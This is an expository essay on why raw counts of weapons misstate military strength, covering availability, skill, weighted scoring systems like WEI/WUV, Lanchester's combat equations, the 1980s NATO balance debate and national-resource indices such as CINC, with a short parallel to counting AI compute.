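# Measuring effective military and AI capability instead of counting assets

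## What a count of assets leaves out

Analysts who compare the strength of states usually begin by counting what each one owns, such as tanks, warships, aircraft and, in recent years, the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose that Country A owns 200 fighter aircraft and Country B owns 120 of the same model. A is short of spare parts, so only 80 of its fighters can fly on a typical day. B keeps three quarters of its fleet in working order, so it can fly 90. B can therefore put more fighters in the air, even though the totals in a yearbook would make A look much stronger.

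The figures 200 and 120 are *raw counts*, the number of assets each actor owns, with no adjustment for quality, condition or crew. A defence planner in either country wants to know about *effective capability*, which is what an actor can do with its assets, for a stated task, against a stated opponent, within a stated time. Armed forces define capability in much the same way. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) defines it as the power to achieve a desired effect in a given environment within a specified time, and to sustain that effect for a set period. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Architecture Framework Version 2.02* also ties it to a desired effect "under specified standards and conditions", and neither definition mentions a quantity of equipment.

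A count of assets also leaves out the opponent. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Marshall argued that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to another country or alliance, and that tables of men and weapons dodge the problem. Marshall was then at RAND, an American research institute, and later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

### Four gaps between owning and doing

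*Quality* is how well an asset does its job compared with others in the same category. In 2015 Iran still held M47 Patton tanks, which entered service in the early 1950s, and a count of main battle tanks treats each one the same as a new tank. Force scores try to correct for this by multiplying the number of each type of weapon by a weight for its quality.

*Availability* is the share of owned assets that work and can be used at a given moment. It can fall while the count rises, as it did for the American F-35 fighter. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Over that period the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800, while the mission capable rate, the percentage of time in which an aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67 percent to 44. Multiplying fleet size by this rate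 shows that the number of usable aircraft rose from about 300 to about 350, an increase of about a sixth, while the whole fleet grew by more than three quarters. The number able to perform all their missions rose from roughly 170 to 200. These estimates are slightly high because the rates cover only aircraft in the hands of F-35 units. Air Force officials told GAO that part of the fall in 2025 came from new aircraft that added to the count but could not perform missions when they arrived because their software was late.

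*Skill* is how well people operate, maintain and command what they have. The strategist Bernard Loo, in RSIS's *Assessing Military Power* (2008), compares two identical Maseratis, only one of which has a Formula One driver. His military example is Iraq, which lost badly in 1991 despite having the world's fourth largest armed forces and an impressive stock of late-1980s Soviet weapons. Loo was among those who had expected a hard fight. But the Coalition also had better equipment, so the war does not cleanly isolate the effect of skill. Marshall's example is better because the French and British forces that the German army quickly beat in 1940 were about its equal in numbers and equipment.

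*Relevance* is how well an asset suits the task and the opponent. A thousand tanks are of little use to a country that has to relieve an island and has no ships to carry them. Relevance depends heavily on distance. The World Economic Forum (2018) includes among its criteria of military power how far from home a state can operate, and whether it can both surge forces quickly and support them for long periods. Marshall describes an attempt to map this, in which analysts drew lines showing how far from home the transport network would let the United States, and then China, supply a standard number of military units. The two sets of lines met rather far into the Asian continent, even in difficult terrain such as India's northern borders. This contradicted what many people then assumed, and counting American and Chinese divisions could not have revealed it.

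Military power depends on the opponent as well as the place. Marshall doubted that it is transitive. If one country is stronger than a second, and the second is stronger than a third, the first might not be stronger than the third. For example, a submarine force might defeat a surface fleet that could defeat a small coastal state, but fail against the coastal state itself because its waters are shallow and full of mines. Raw counts always rank countries in a single order, even though no such order may exist.

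Closing one gap in a count doesn't always bring the estimate nearer the truth, because different corrections can favour different sides. If the two air forces were fighting over an island 150 kilometres from A's bases and 900 from B's, B's pilots would burn most of their fuel on the way there and back, while A's could fly several times a day. A's 80 available aircraft might well dominate B's 90. The raw count favoured A, adjusting for availability favoured B, and adjusting for distance as well favours A again, so an analyst who adjusted only for availability would have done worse than one who used the raw count.

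### Inputs, capability and outcomes

Much of the confusion about military power comes from using one word for inputs, capability and outcomes. Inputs are what goes into a force, such as money, people and weapons. Capability is what the force could do. Outcomes are what happens when it tries, including who wins. The Australian manual describes a chain in which funding pays for inputs, inputs combine into capability, capability produces effects in operations, and those effects serve the government's objectives.

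Weapons are a small part of what goes into military capability. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Lessons in Managing the Australian Army's Capability* lists ten inputs: major equipment, organisation, command, personnel, collective training, facilities, supplies, support, industry and data. None of them is a capability by itself. Dougherty (2022) similarly argues in *Strange Debacle* that aircraft, ships, tanks and missiles are just weapons without information, command and logistics.

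Much can be lost at each step from money to weapons, from weapons to capability, and from capability to victory. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Meisel, Moyer and Guberlet estimated each country's share of the world's medium and heavy military equipment, weighted by technological generation. In 2015 Saudi Arabia accounted for 5.2 percent of world military spending and about 1 percent of the weighted equipment, while Russia accounted for 4 percent of the spending and 9.1 percent of the equipment. These figures cover only the first step, from money to weapons. Some of the difference is an artefact of comparing yearly spending with equipment built up over decades (Russia inherited a lot of its equipment), and budgets also pay for wages and fuel.

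Nobody can observe capability directly in peacetime. An inspector can watch a squadron's maintenance records, flying hours and performance in exercises, but these are all inputs or rehearsals. Capability is the ability to produce an effect on an opponent who is trying to prevent it, and in peacetime there is no such opponent. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) use dozens of indicators in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, but they describe the military part of their framework as a set of input measures that should precede combat analysis, not replace it. Combat analysis is also limited because, as Marshall noted, feasible calculations tend to assume that both sides handle their forces equally well, which the history of war does not support.

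Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, experts grossly overestimated its forces, expected a quick and decisive war, and were remarkably certain of both, according to O'Brien in *The Russia-Ukraine War*. Dougherty, who had worked in the Pentagon, gives a more forgiving account, in which analysts assumed that Russia would follow its own doctrine, but its commanders sent small units forward without support. American analysts had also mostly studied wars between Russia and NATO, such as a limited thrust into the Baltic states, so they knew about Russia's capability for a different task.

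Dougherty then imagines the same army with a single commander, trained and informed troops, and a limited aim such as seizing the Donbas region. Dougherty thinks it might still have failed but probably would not have looked so inept. If that is right, the outcome in early 2022 reflected a bad plan as well as a weak force, so even a war gives only indirect evidence of capability. Many forces lack even this evidence. China's army has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Dougherty calls its likely performance a massive unknown.

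### The case for counting

Given all this, one might expect serious analysts to have abandoned counts. They have not, and some of their reasons are good.

Counts are easy to produce and rely on things outsiders can see. A satellite can photograph an airfield, and a yearbook such as *The Military Balance*, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, can list every country's major weapons. Marshall complained in 1966 that such listings left readers to judge the balance of power for themselves, but in the same passage called them very useful. Loo's explanation for the habit is that analysts can count assets but not skill, dedication or *esprit de corps*. Tellis and colleagues add that observable resources let an analyst rank many states consistently.

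Carafano (2014), in *Measuring Military Power*, complains that each of the Pentagon's four-yearly defence reviews used its own framework and metrics, which made the series almost useless for tracking American strength over time. Carafano wants measures that are transparent, verifiable and repeatable from year to year. The list Carafano proposes covers not only the size and make-up of forces but also their technical sophistication, readiness and ability to keep fighting. Plain counts meet the three criteria more easily than anything else on the list. A crude measure that stays the same for forty years can show a trend that a subtler one, revised at every edition, will hide. Marshall later came to a similar view, quoted by Meisel, Moyer and Guberlet, that broad measures help in understanding long-term trends even though "they clearly fail as predictors" of battles.

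Hardware also limits what skill can do. Loo, who thinks analysts rely too heavily on hardware, imagines the First World War ace Manfred von Richthofen in a triplane against a novice in an F-16, and gives the ace no chance. Bowers and Hiim (2026) argue that counting ships and comparing budgets misses most of the military competition between the United States and China, in part because China can concentrate its forces near Taiwan while American forces are spread around the world. But they concede that the old measures still matter, such as the size of each side's missile stocks.

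Caution is another reason to count assets, because someone who counts every enemy tank as a working tank with a competent crew will rarely underestimate the enemy. Dougherty defends this approach because overestimating a foe wastes money or misses opportunities, while underestimating one can end in catastrophe. That seems reasonable for a planner choosing aircraft that will serve for decades, but it hurt Ukraine. O'Brien reports that analysts argued for years against sending Ukraine crucial military aid because they thought Russia would win too quickly for it to make a difference. Overestimating Russia left Ukraine, the weaker side, without weapons it could have used.

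The case for simple counts is strongest in arms control. Marshall observed that disarmament proposals almost always aimed at symmetrical forces, which he found rather unthinking. At the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. Soviet delegates argued that any surprise attack would require ground forces to mobilise and move forward, so inspectors needed to watch only a narrow zone in Central Europe. Marshall thought the West could have offered a trade in which each side watched the forces it feared most, but nobody proposed it. He blamed a notion of fairness and a wish to avoid the difficult analysis that an unequal bargain would require.

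The wish to avoid that analysis deserves more sympathy than Marshall gives it. Two hostile governments are much more likely to agree on what counts as a missile than on how many poorly trained crews equal one good one. Each would have a motive to understate the skill of its own crews and overstate that of the other side's, and inspectors could not settle the matter. A treaty that sets equal numbers may leave the parties quite unequal in capability, but each can check whether the other has complied.

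### Rival approaches, and the same problem in AI

Scholars disagree about which of the missing things matters most. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, as the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts, sorted theories of victory into those that stress numbers, those that stress technology and those that stress the way forces fight. The practical methods of estimating effective capability fall into four groups:

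- Weighted counts keep the inventory but give each weapon a score for its quality, then add up the scores or feed them into equations of combat.
- Net resources start from a country's whole economy and population, and subtract what it must spend on feeding, policing and governing its people.
- Theories of how forces fight put most of the weight on *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its weapons and people.
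- Net assessment compares two sides in one particular contest, and considers their aims, plans, geography and weaknesses as well as their forces.

Several of these can draw on readiness ratings, in which armed forces grade how fully their own units could carry out their assigned tasks now.

AI raises the same problem because its most visible input is also hardware. *Compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from specialised chips, and analysts can compare companies or states by how many they own. This count has the same four gaps. Chips differ in speed, which analysts handle by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. Some chips sit idle because they lack electricity or have broken down. Some engineering teams get more out of a cluster than others. And a collection of small, scattered data centres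 may be good for *inference*, which means running an existing model, but poor for training a very large new one.

The chain from inputs to outcomes also applies to AI. The inputs are chips, power and researchers, which produce models with certain abilities, and the outcome is the work those models get done. AI is easier to measure than an army in one respect, because anyone with access to a model can test it without waiting for a war. But a test is more like a military exercise than a campaign, and a developer may keep its best model private. Chips are often the easiest thing to count for an outsider who wants to compare two developers or a government that wants to limit one.

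## Weighted counts and combat equations

A raw count treats a 1950s tank the same as a new one. A force score tries to correct this by giving the new tank more points. Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* gives a simple example in which a light infantry battalion is worth 1 point and an armoured battalion is worth 4. Three light infantry battalions would then score lower than one armoured battalion.

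The values in that example are made up. Most of the disagreement about weighted counts is over where armies and scholars should get the values they use to score real forces.

### How the US Army scored a division

The US Army has compared forces by firepower scores since at least its Louisiana manoeuvres of 1941. It developed its best-known system, WEI/WUV (pronounced "wee-wuv"), in the early 1970s. Major General Paul Gorman, then the senior American intelligence officer for conventional forces, explained the system in a secret 1979 article for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. The calculation has four steps.

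The first is to give each weapon a weighted effectiveness index (WEI), which compares it with a standard weapon of the same kind. One version for tanks was:

WEI = 0.60 × firepower + 0.15 × mobility + 0.25 × survivability

Analysts chose the three coefficients by polling military professionals, and Gorman remarks that American soldiers tend to emphasise firepower. Firepower was a weighted sum of seven comparisons with the standard tank. The lethality of a shot had a weight of 59 percent, time to fire 13 percent, and ammunition on board 10 percent. With the American M60A1 set at 1.00, the Soviet T-62 scored 1.17, the West German Leopard II 1.34 and the Soviet T-72 1.37.

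Next, each of nine categories of weapon gets its own weight, because a good rifle isn't worth as much as a good tank. In one set of weights, tanks had 64 in attack and 55 in defence, while small arms had 1 and 1.2. The third step is to multiply each weapon's index by its category weight and by the number of such weapons in the unit, and add up the results. The total is the unit's weighted unit value (WUV).

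Finally, the analyst divides this total by the value of an American armoured division on the defensive, which was 53,651 in 1978. The result is in *armored division equivalents*, or ADEs. A Soviet tank division scored 37,889 on the attack, so it was worth 0.71 ADEs.

Here is the same calculation for two imaginary forces that own only tanks and rifles. Force A has 6,000 rifles and 300 tanks with an index of 1.2. Force B has 16,000 rifles and 200 tanks with an index of 1.0. All the rifles have an index of 1.0.

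| | Tanks | Rifles | Total | ADEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A attacking | 300 × 1.2 × 64 = 23,040 | 6,000 × 1 = 6,000 | 29,040 | 0.54 |
| B attacking | 200 × 1.0 × 64 = 12,800 | 16,000 × 1 = 16,000 | 28,800 | 0.54 |
| A defending | 300 × 1.2 × 55 = 19,800 | 6,000 × 1.2 = 7,200 | 27,000 | 0.50 |
| B defending | 200 × 1.0 × 55 = 11,000 | 16,000 × 1.2 = 19,200 | 30,200 | 0.56 |

A is very slightly stronger in attack and B is clearly stronger in defence, although neither inventory has changed.

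Weighting greatly changed estimates of the balance in Europe. In 1977 James Carson, a CIA analyst, found that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had 2.3 times as many divisions as NATO but only 1.7 times as many ADEs. American and West German divisions were much larger than Soviet ones, so counting divisions had overstated the Pact's relative strength.

The method was also good at showing change. Philip Karber, an analyst at the BDM Corporation, calculated that since 1965 NATO's total score had risen by 42 percent and the Pact's by 69 percent, which left the Pact ahead by 1.85 to 1. Its lead in 1965 must therefore have been about 1.55 to 1. Counts of divisions and soldiers had shown little change over those years, because most of the growth was in the number and quality of weapons inside each division.

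But Carson and Karber had used the same method at about the same time and got 1.7 and 1.85. Gorman's article offers some clues to why the results differed. In Karber's charts, the T-62 scores the same as the M60A1 instead of 17 percent higher, and the T-72's lead is 18 percent instead of 37. The counts underneath the weights could be wrong too. Gorman took command of an American mechanised division in Germany in July 1977, and by his account it had 392 tanks. Carson's paper, published a month later by an American intelligence agency, listed 270 for a division of that type, so the agency's figures for Soviet divisions also deserve some caution.

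Gorman thought WEI/WUV worked best for trends and local comparisons, and worst for predicting campaigns. His favourite example was France in 1940. Karber's team scored the German and Allied armies before the German attack and found them about even overall. But the Germans had put 45 divisions opposite 15 Allied ones in the Ardennes, where their advantage in weighted scores was 4 to 1. Another 48 German divisions tied down 101 Allied ones elsewhere. Marshall had used the same campaign to show how much skill matters, and part of the Germans' skill was in concentrating their forces where they had the advantage.

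### Lanchester's two laws

A score measures the size of an advantage before the fighting starts. To estimate how that advantage will affect the battle, an analyst also needs a model of how losses happen. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), and most later combat equations either build on them or were developed as alternatives to them.

Suppose that R is the number of Red units still fighting and B is the number of Blue units. In the first case both sides use aimed fire. Each shooter picks a target it can see, notices when the target is out of action, and moves on to another. Red's losses then depend on how many Blue shooters there are and how good each one is, and the same holds for Blue:

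dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

Here b is the number of Red units that one Blue shooter destroys in a unit of time, and r is the equivalent for Red. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time and leaves dR/dB = bB/rR, which rearranges to rR dR = bB dB. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the forces are R₀ and B₀, gives the *square law*:

r(R₀² − R²) = b(B₀² − B²)

So each side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 1,000 units fight 500 of equal quality until the smaller force is gone, the larger force has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, units left, so it loses 134 units while destroying 500. A side outnumbered two to one needs units four times as good to match its opponent's strength. This is because when 1,000 shooters face 500, there are two shooters for every target on the smaller side and half a shooter for every target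 on the larger side, so each unit in the smaller force comes under four times as much fire.

In the second case the fire isn't aimed at anything in particular, like artillery shelling a wood that has enemy troops somewhere in it. The more troops there are in the wood, the more each shell will hit, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

dR/dt = −b\*BR

dB/dt = −r\*RB

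The coefficients now mean something different. As Charles Kupchan points out in a review of these models, *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989), b\* is the *fraction* of the Red force that one Blue shooter destroys in a unit of time. Dividing as before gives dR/dB = b\*/r\*, and integrating gives the *linear law*:

r\*(R₀ − R) = b\*(B₀ − B)

Strength is now quality multiplied by the unsquared number of units. The side with 1,000 units would have 500 left, and the smaller side would need only twice the quality to match the larger one. A series of one-on-one duels gives the same result, as when two forces meet in a pass so narrow that the extra soldiers have to wait to fight.

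A WUV total treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so a hundred tanks with an index of 2 count for as much as two hundred with an index of 1. That is correct under the linear law. Under the square law, if an index of 2 means that a tank destroys enemies twice as fast, the hundred better tanks have half the strength of the two hundred (2 × 100² against 200²). A simple sum could therefore badly overrate a small, modern force in open country.

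The square law should suit battles in which everyone can see and reach everyone else, such as tank battles in a desert or naval battles. The linear law suits area bombardment and battles on terrain that keeps most of a force out of the fight. Neither suits a whole theatre of war, where a tank in Bavaria can't fire at anything near Hamburg.

Battle records give only patchy support to either. The square law's most famous success is the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the law closely fitted daily American losses, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he tested only half of the model. In the 1960s, Robert Helmbold compared Lanchester's theory with larger collections of battles and found that each soldier in the larger force generally contributed less as its advantage in numbers grew. Crowding would explain this, since a road or a ridge has room for only so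 many troops. Kupchan warns that all such studies rely on incomplete and unreliable records.

### The argument over NATO and the Warsaw Pact

In the 1980s, American scholars used scores and equations to argue over whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack on West Germany without nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer and the analyst Joshua Epstein carried on much of the debate in the journal *International Security*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the debate was part of a larger political fight over the Reagan administration's policy towards the Soviet Union.

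In "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe" (1982), Mearsheimer relied on the *3:1 rule*, a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. British planners used it before the First World War, and the US Army put it in a field manual in 1976. By most estimates the Pact's overall lead in ADEs was less than two to one, so it could reach three to one only by concentrating its forces in a few places.

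The number of ADEs NATO needed depends heavily on which force ratio one thinks is safe. Andrew Hamilton, another participant in the debate, estimated that after 100 days of mobilisation the Pact would have about 81 ADEs in Central Europe and NATO about 46. If NATO could hold when outnumbered three to one, it needed only 27 and had 19 to spare. It needed about 40 at two to one and 54 at 1.5 to one, and if it needed parity, it was 35 short. Kupchan notes that the American policy debate was about adding or removing one or two ADEs.

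The ratio also depended on when the attack came. Hamilton's ratio is about 1.8 to one after 100 days, but he thought it would be above two to one after only two weeks, so an early Soviet attack would face a weaker NATO.

A 1979 Pentagon study, which Gorman describes in his CIA article, considered how far the Pact could concentrate its forces in an attack by 89 divisions in 1984. The Pact could reach about 6 to 1 against one German and one British corps while keeping an advantage along the whole front, or 8.3 to 1 if it accepted equality everywhere else. The political scientist Barry Posen, however, thought that at most about one ADE per 12.5 kilometres of front could fight at once. On that limit, a sector 50 kilometres wide has room for four attacking ADEs, and the rest must wait behind them while the defender brings up reserves.

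Epstein attacked the rule itself, citing nine historical battles in which, he argued, the attacker broke through with less than three to one. Mearsheimer replied that Epstein had used faulty data and ignored surprise and troop quality. He adjusted the ratios for quality and circumstances with a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose combat effectiveness values rate how well armies fight. He found that the attacker then had more than three to one in seven of the nine battles and close to it in the other two.

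This reply rescued the rule but made it very hard to test. Kupchan agrees that Epstein's nine cases do not clearly refute the rule, but points out that Dupuy's formula measures something quite different from ADEs, which leave out troop quality and tactics. Mearsheimer thought ADEs were fine for Europe because the two sides' soldiers were about equally skilled, and that analysts should adjust them elsewhere. He didn't explain how, so an analyst can choose the measure of strength after seeing who won. An army study of 598 battles did not settle whether the rule holds, since many of the battles were not attempts to break through and the defenders did not always have prepared positions.

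Posen (1984) took a more flexible approach in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*. He argued that NATO had to assess the balance carefully before it could choose sensibly among possible improvements to its forces. He started from ADE scores but multiplied NATO's by 1.5 to correct what he saw as the scoring's bias towards firepower. Applied to Hamilton's figures, that multiplier raises NATO from 46 to 69 and cuts the Pact's lead from about 1.8:1 to about 1.2:1.

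Posen then used a model by Richard Kugler to ask whether NATO would run out of troops to hold the front. As an attacker advances, the front bulges and lengthens, so the defender has more ground to cover with fewer troops. The user sets how quickly each side's divisions arrive, how densely they can pack into the front, how fast they take losses, how many attackers fall for each defender, and how fast the attacker advances. These inputs cover most of what people disagreed about, including mobilisation and tactics. The model calculates what follows from them, and a sceptic can change any of them and run it again. It can't show that the inputs are right, and Posen made fairly modest claims for it.

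Epstein thought Lanchester's laws unrealistic because the two sides simply stand and shoot until one is gone. In his *adaptive dynamic model*, each side has a rate of loss that it will tolerate. When the defender's daily losses exceed its threshold, it falls back until they drop. The attacker presses harder or eases off to keep its own losses near its threshold. The model therefore calculates losses and the movement of the front, which the user has to enter in Posen's model.

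Underneath is some simple arithmetic for each day of ground combat. If the attacker loses a fraction A of its force and E attackers fall for every defender, then:

R(next day) = R − A × R

B(next day) = B − (A × R)/E

Kupchan works through a case in which the attacker loses 5 percent of its force a day and 1.4 attackers are lost for every defender. If 1,400 attackers meet 1,000 defenders, 1,330 and 950 remain after a day, and the ratio stays at 1.4 to one for as long as they fight. If 2,800 attackers meet 1,000 defenders, the ratio rises from 2.8 to about 3 after one day and above 3.1 after two, and it keeps rising. If the ratio starts below 1.4, it falls, and the defender eventually outnumbers the attacker. The political scientist Stephen Biddle identified this tipping point, which occurs where the initial force ratio equals E, here 1.4. In this simplified version, the winner depends on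 whether the initial force ratio is above or below a number the analyst had to estimate in advance.

The critics also doubted the model's assumption that retreat always reduces the defender's losses. Kupchan gives two counterexamples from the Second World War. In Tunisia in May 1943, British and American troops caught withdrawing German and Italian forces and routed them. At Jitra in Malaya in December 1941, an Indian unit halted a Japanese attack, received an order to pull back that afternoon, and collapsed within about 90 minutes. Officers Kupchan consulted did not think losses of 5 percent a day, or any other fixed rate, would reliably make a commander withdraw.

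Small changes in the inputs had large effects. When Epstein lowered the tolerable daily loss from 5 percent to 3, the same side won but the front moved by as much as 300 kilometres. Douglas Karo of MIT reran Epstein's scenarios for a Soviet attack in the Persian Gulf and found that changing force sizes or effectiveness by about 5 percent could change the winner in several of them. Epstein had used these scenarios to argue that five American divisions and six wings of aircraft would be enough, although the planned force had up to seven divisions and ten wings. Nobody knew the effectiveness of a Soviet division to within 5 percent, so the model could not support a recommendation that precise.

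The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, still used Epstein's equations in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988). Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, took a gloomier view based on a series of analyses going back to 1974. Much later, White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, called Mearsheimer's claims about NATO's capability clearly wrong, though no war had tested them.

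Kupchan concluded that no existing model could definitively determine how much force NATO needed. He saw some benefit in this, because uncertainty about the result should also deter an attacker. That seems right for a cautious government that finds peace tolerable, but Kupchan conceded that leaders under severe stress may instead react to uncertainty by oversimplifying.

### Newer indices

The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) recounts that WEI/WUV spread throughout the Defense Department, which then gradually abandoned it because it was so subjective. Scholars have meanwhile revived weighted counting for a different purpose, comparing many countries over long periods.

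The Military Equipment Index, whose figures for Russian and Saudi equipment appeared earlier, covers more than 180 countries from 1970 to 2015. The Modern War Institute article explains how Meisel, Moyer and Guberlet set its weights. They sorted equipment into more than four dozen types, and each type into technological generations based on offensive power, defences, manoeuvrability and networking. They then gave each generation a weight by judgement, adjusting it repeatedly as they compared the results with a raw count. They also tried other experts' weights, including the old WEI scores, to see how much the results changed. They counted equipment in storage, reasoning that a country could get most of it working within a year. That choice must favour countries with many old tanks in storage.

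The index puts the United States at 30.5 percent of the world's weighted equipment in 2015 and China at 8.7, just behind Russia.

*Material military power* (Souva 2023) goes back much further, covering every year from 1865 to 2019. Souva argues that the usual measures track *latent* power, meaning the resources from which a country could build an army, and include major weapons only indirectly. His own measure gives most of the weight to major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

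The difference shows in the Correlates of War project's material capabilities index, which combines military spending and personnel with population and industrial production. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Contemporary Trends in Militarisation* (2024) reports that by 2016 this index gave China nearly 25 percent of the world total and the United States less than 15. So the United States has over three times China's share if one weighs equipment, but well under China's share if one adds population and industrial production. Changing the value assigned to a T-72 could not alter the result that much. The latent measure may well be the better guide to a war that lasts years, and Souva's to one that lasts weeks.

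The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, has a scoring system of its own. A fifth-generation fighter earns 50 points and a 4.5-generation fighter 25. A nuclear submarine earns 1,500 and an aircraft carrier 2,000. It also adjusts for an air force's combat experience and readiness. The results for navies in 2022 look odd at first sight:

| Country | Ships | Naval score |
|---|---|---|
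| United States | 224 | 1.00 |
| Russia | 126 | 0.90 |
| China | 212 | 0.90 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 0.83 |

The Royal Navy scores five sixths as high as the US Navy, which is far stronger, so the scale must be compressed. Russia ranks just ahead of China despite having far fewer ships, because it has many more submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. Those submarines exist mainly to deter a nuclear attack. In a contest over the waters around Taiwan, they would matter much less than China's frigates and corvettes, which earn few points, so a plain count of ships might be the better guide.

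Weapon quality can count for little in a broader index. For *Technology, maintenance and range*, Australia's Lowy Institute asks experts to rate each country's weapons on those three things. The ratings make up 0.55 percent of the institute's overall power score, while military capability as a whole makes up 17.5 percent.

### Are the weights only opinions?

The main objection to all these scores is that the weights are judgements, and no single set could be right for every situation. An anti-tank missile is very useful against an armoured division in open country but of little use against guerrillas in a city. WEI/WUV's designers accepted part of this and used different category weights for Central Europe, Northeast Asia and the Persian Gulf, and for attack and defence. Kupchan records that a later version gave less weight to firepower and more to mobility and survivability, so an unchanged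 division could receive a different score.

Analysts can derive the weights from combat or from a simulation of it. In *A Method for Determining Individual and Combined Weapons Effectiveness Measures*, Holter derived values for American and Soviet weapons from a detailed computer simulation of fighting in Western Europe in about 1976. The Dupuy Institute's *Theoretical Lethality Index (TLI)* describes another approach, the *antipotential-potential method*, which infers a weapon's value from its ability to destroy opposing forces. Destroying a more valuable weapon should count for more, but that weapon's value depends on what it can destroy, so the analyst has to solve for all the values together.

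Weapon values are easy to calculate when there are only two weapons. Suppose a Blue tank destroys 0.2 Red missile teams a day and a Red missile team destroys 0.05 Blue tanks a day. The tank's value is proportional to 0.2 times the team's value, and the team's value is proportional, with the same constant, to 0.05 times the tank's. The only ratio that satisfies both is √(0.2/0.05), so a tank is worth two missile teams. Lanchester's square law gives the same answer, because 100 tanks would exactly match 200 teams. If the fight moves into woods, where each tank destroys 0.1 teams a day and each team destroys 0.1 tanks, a tank is worth one team.

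Calculating a tank's worth from combat equations is a real improvement on asking officers to vote on it. But the calculation still needs the rates at which weapons destroy each other, and these have to come from a test range, a past battle or a simulation with its own assumptions. The result also applies to only one opponent on one kind of ground, which is an advantage for an analyst with a specific question. *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations* (Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen, 2022), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, takes this approach and compares weapon systems by how well they carry out a specified set of tasks. The approach is much less useful for ranking 180 countries, because there is no single battle to simulate.

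Defenders of general indices instead reply that nobody can avoid weights. A raw count gives every item a weight of 1, which is surely a worse judgement than most experts would make. Military spending is weighted by prices, and the Modern War Institute article adds that governments hide or misreport much of it. The objection would defeat an index only if reasonable changes in the weights changed the answer, which an analyst can check. The American lead in equipment in 2015 was so large that hardly any plausible weights would remove it. Russia led China by only 9.1 percent to 8.7 that year, and raising the value of Chinese equipment by about 5 percent would have put China ahead.

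## Net national resources instead of gross totals

An inventory lists what a country has already bought, but in a long war or a decades-long rivalry, what it can afford to build next matters more. Many scholars therefore compare whole economies and populations instead. They disagree about whether to count everything a country has or only the surplus left after it has fed, policed and governed its people.

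### How CINC works

The best-known gross total is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), the index that put China far ahead of the United States in 2016. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and uses six numbers for each country: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. The calculation turns each number into a share of the world total and averages the six shares:

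CINC = (population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + personnel share + military spending share) / 6

Suppose a country has 20 percent of the world's people, 18 percent of its city dwellers, 12 percent of its steel production, 10 percent of its energy consumption, 14 percent of its soldiers and 4 percent of its military spending. These shares average 13 percent, so the country scores 0.13. A country with 100 percent of all six would score 1. The United States in 1945 has the highest score so far, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page in peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research.

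Anyone can check this formula, and few other measures go back two centuries. But Correlates of War warns that the quality of the data varies greatly between countries and years. A typing error once put Russia's military personnel for 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about 1 million. Correcting that number cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Better data would not remove CINC's oddest results. Shaw points out in *The Topography of Geopolitics* that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on CINC in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed. China drew level with the United States in 2004, when few people thought the two were equally powerful. The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, since a state can have a strong army and still fall apart politically. But CINC is hard to trust as a measure of national strength when it showed no sign of Soviet trouble.

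### Costs that CINC counts as strength

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks the problem is that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, are gross measures. *The Power of Nations* (Beckley 2018) proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets by deducting three kinds of cost.

*Production costs* are the resources a country uses up, such as raw materials, and the damage it does, such as pollution, in creating wealth and military forces. GDP leaves out the materials that firms buy from each other, but it does not subtract the harm done by a polluted river, and it adds the wages of the people who clean the river up. CINC even gives a higher score to a country that burns twice as much coal as another to make the same goods.

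*Welfare costs* are the resources needed to keep the population alive and functioning, such as food, health care, education and pensions. Adding a million subsistence farmers raises a country's CINC score, even though they eat most of what they grow and leave little for the government to tax.

*Security costs* are the resources a country uses to police itself and protect itself from its neighbours. A soldier who guards a restless province can't also fight abroad, but CINC counts that soldier in full.

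All three costs tend to be high in poor countries with large populations, so gross measures overstate those countries' resources the most. Beckley applied the argument to China in the book *Unrivaled*. In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Layne summarises Beckley as saying that China's output is huge, but the country has to support loss-making companies and feed, police, protect and clean up after a fifth of the world's people.

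### GDP multiplied by GDP per person

Ideally an analyst would draw up a full balance sheet for every country, but nobody has the data to do this for enough countries and years. Beckley therefore uses a shortcut, which Shaw traces to a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

Net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

GDP stands for the size of a country's resources, and GDP per person stands for how efficiently it uses them. The score is the product of the two. A country with a GDP of 20 and a GDP per person of 20 scores 400. One with a GDP of 15 and a GDP per person of 60 scores 900, more than twice as much, although its economy is a quarter smaller.

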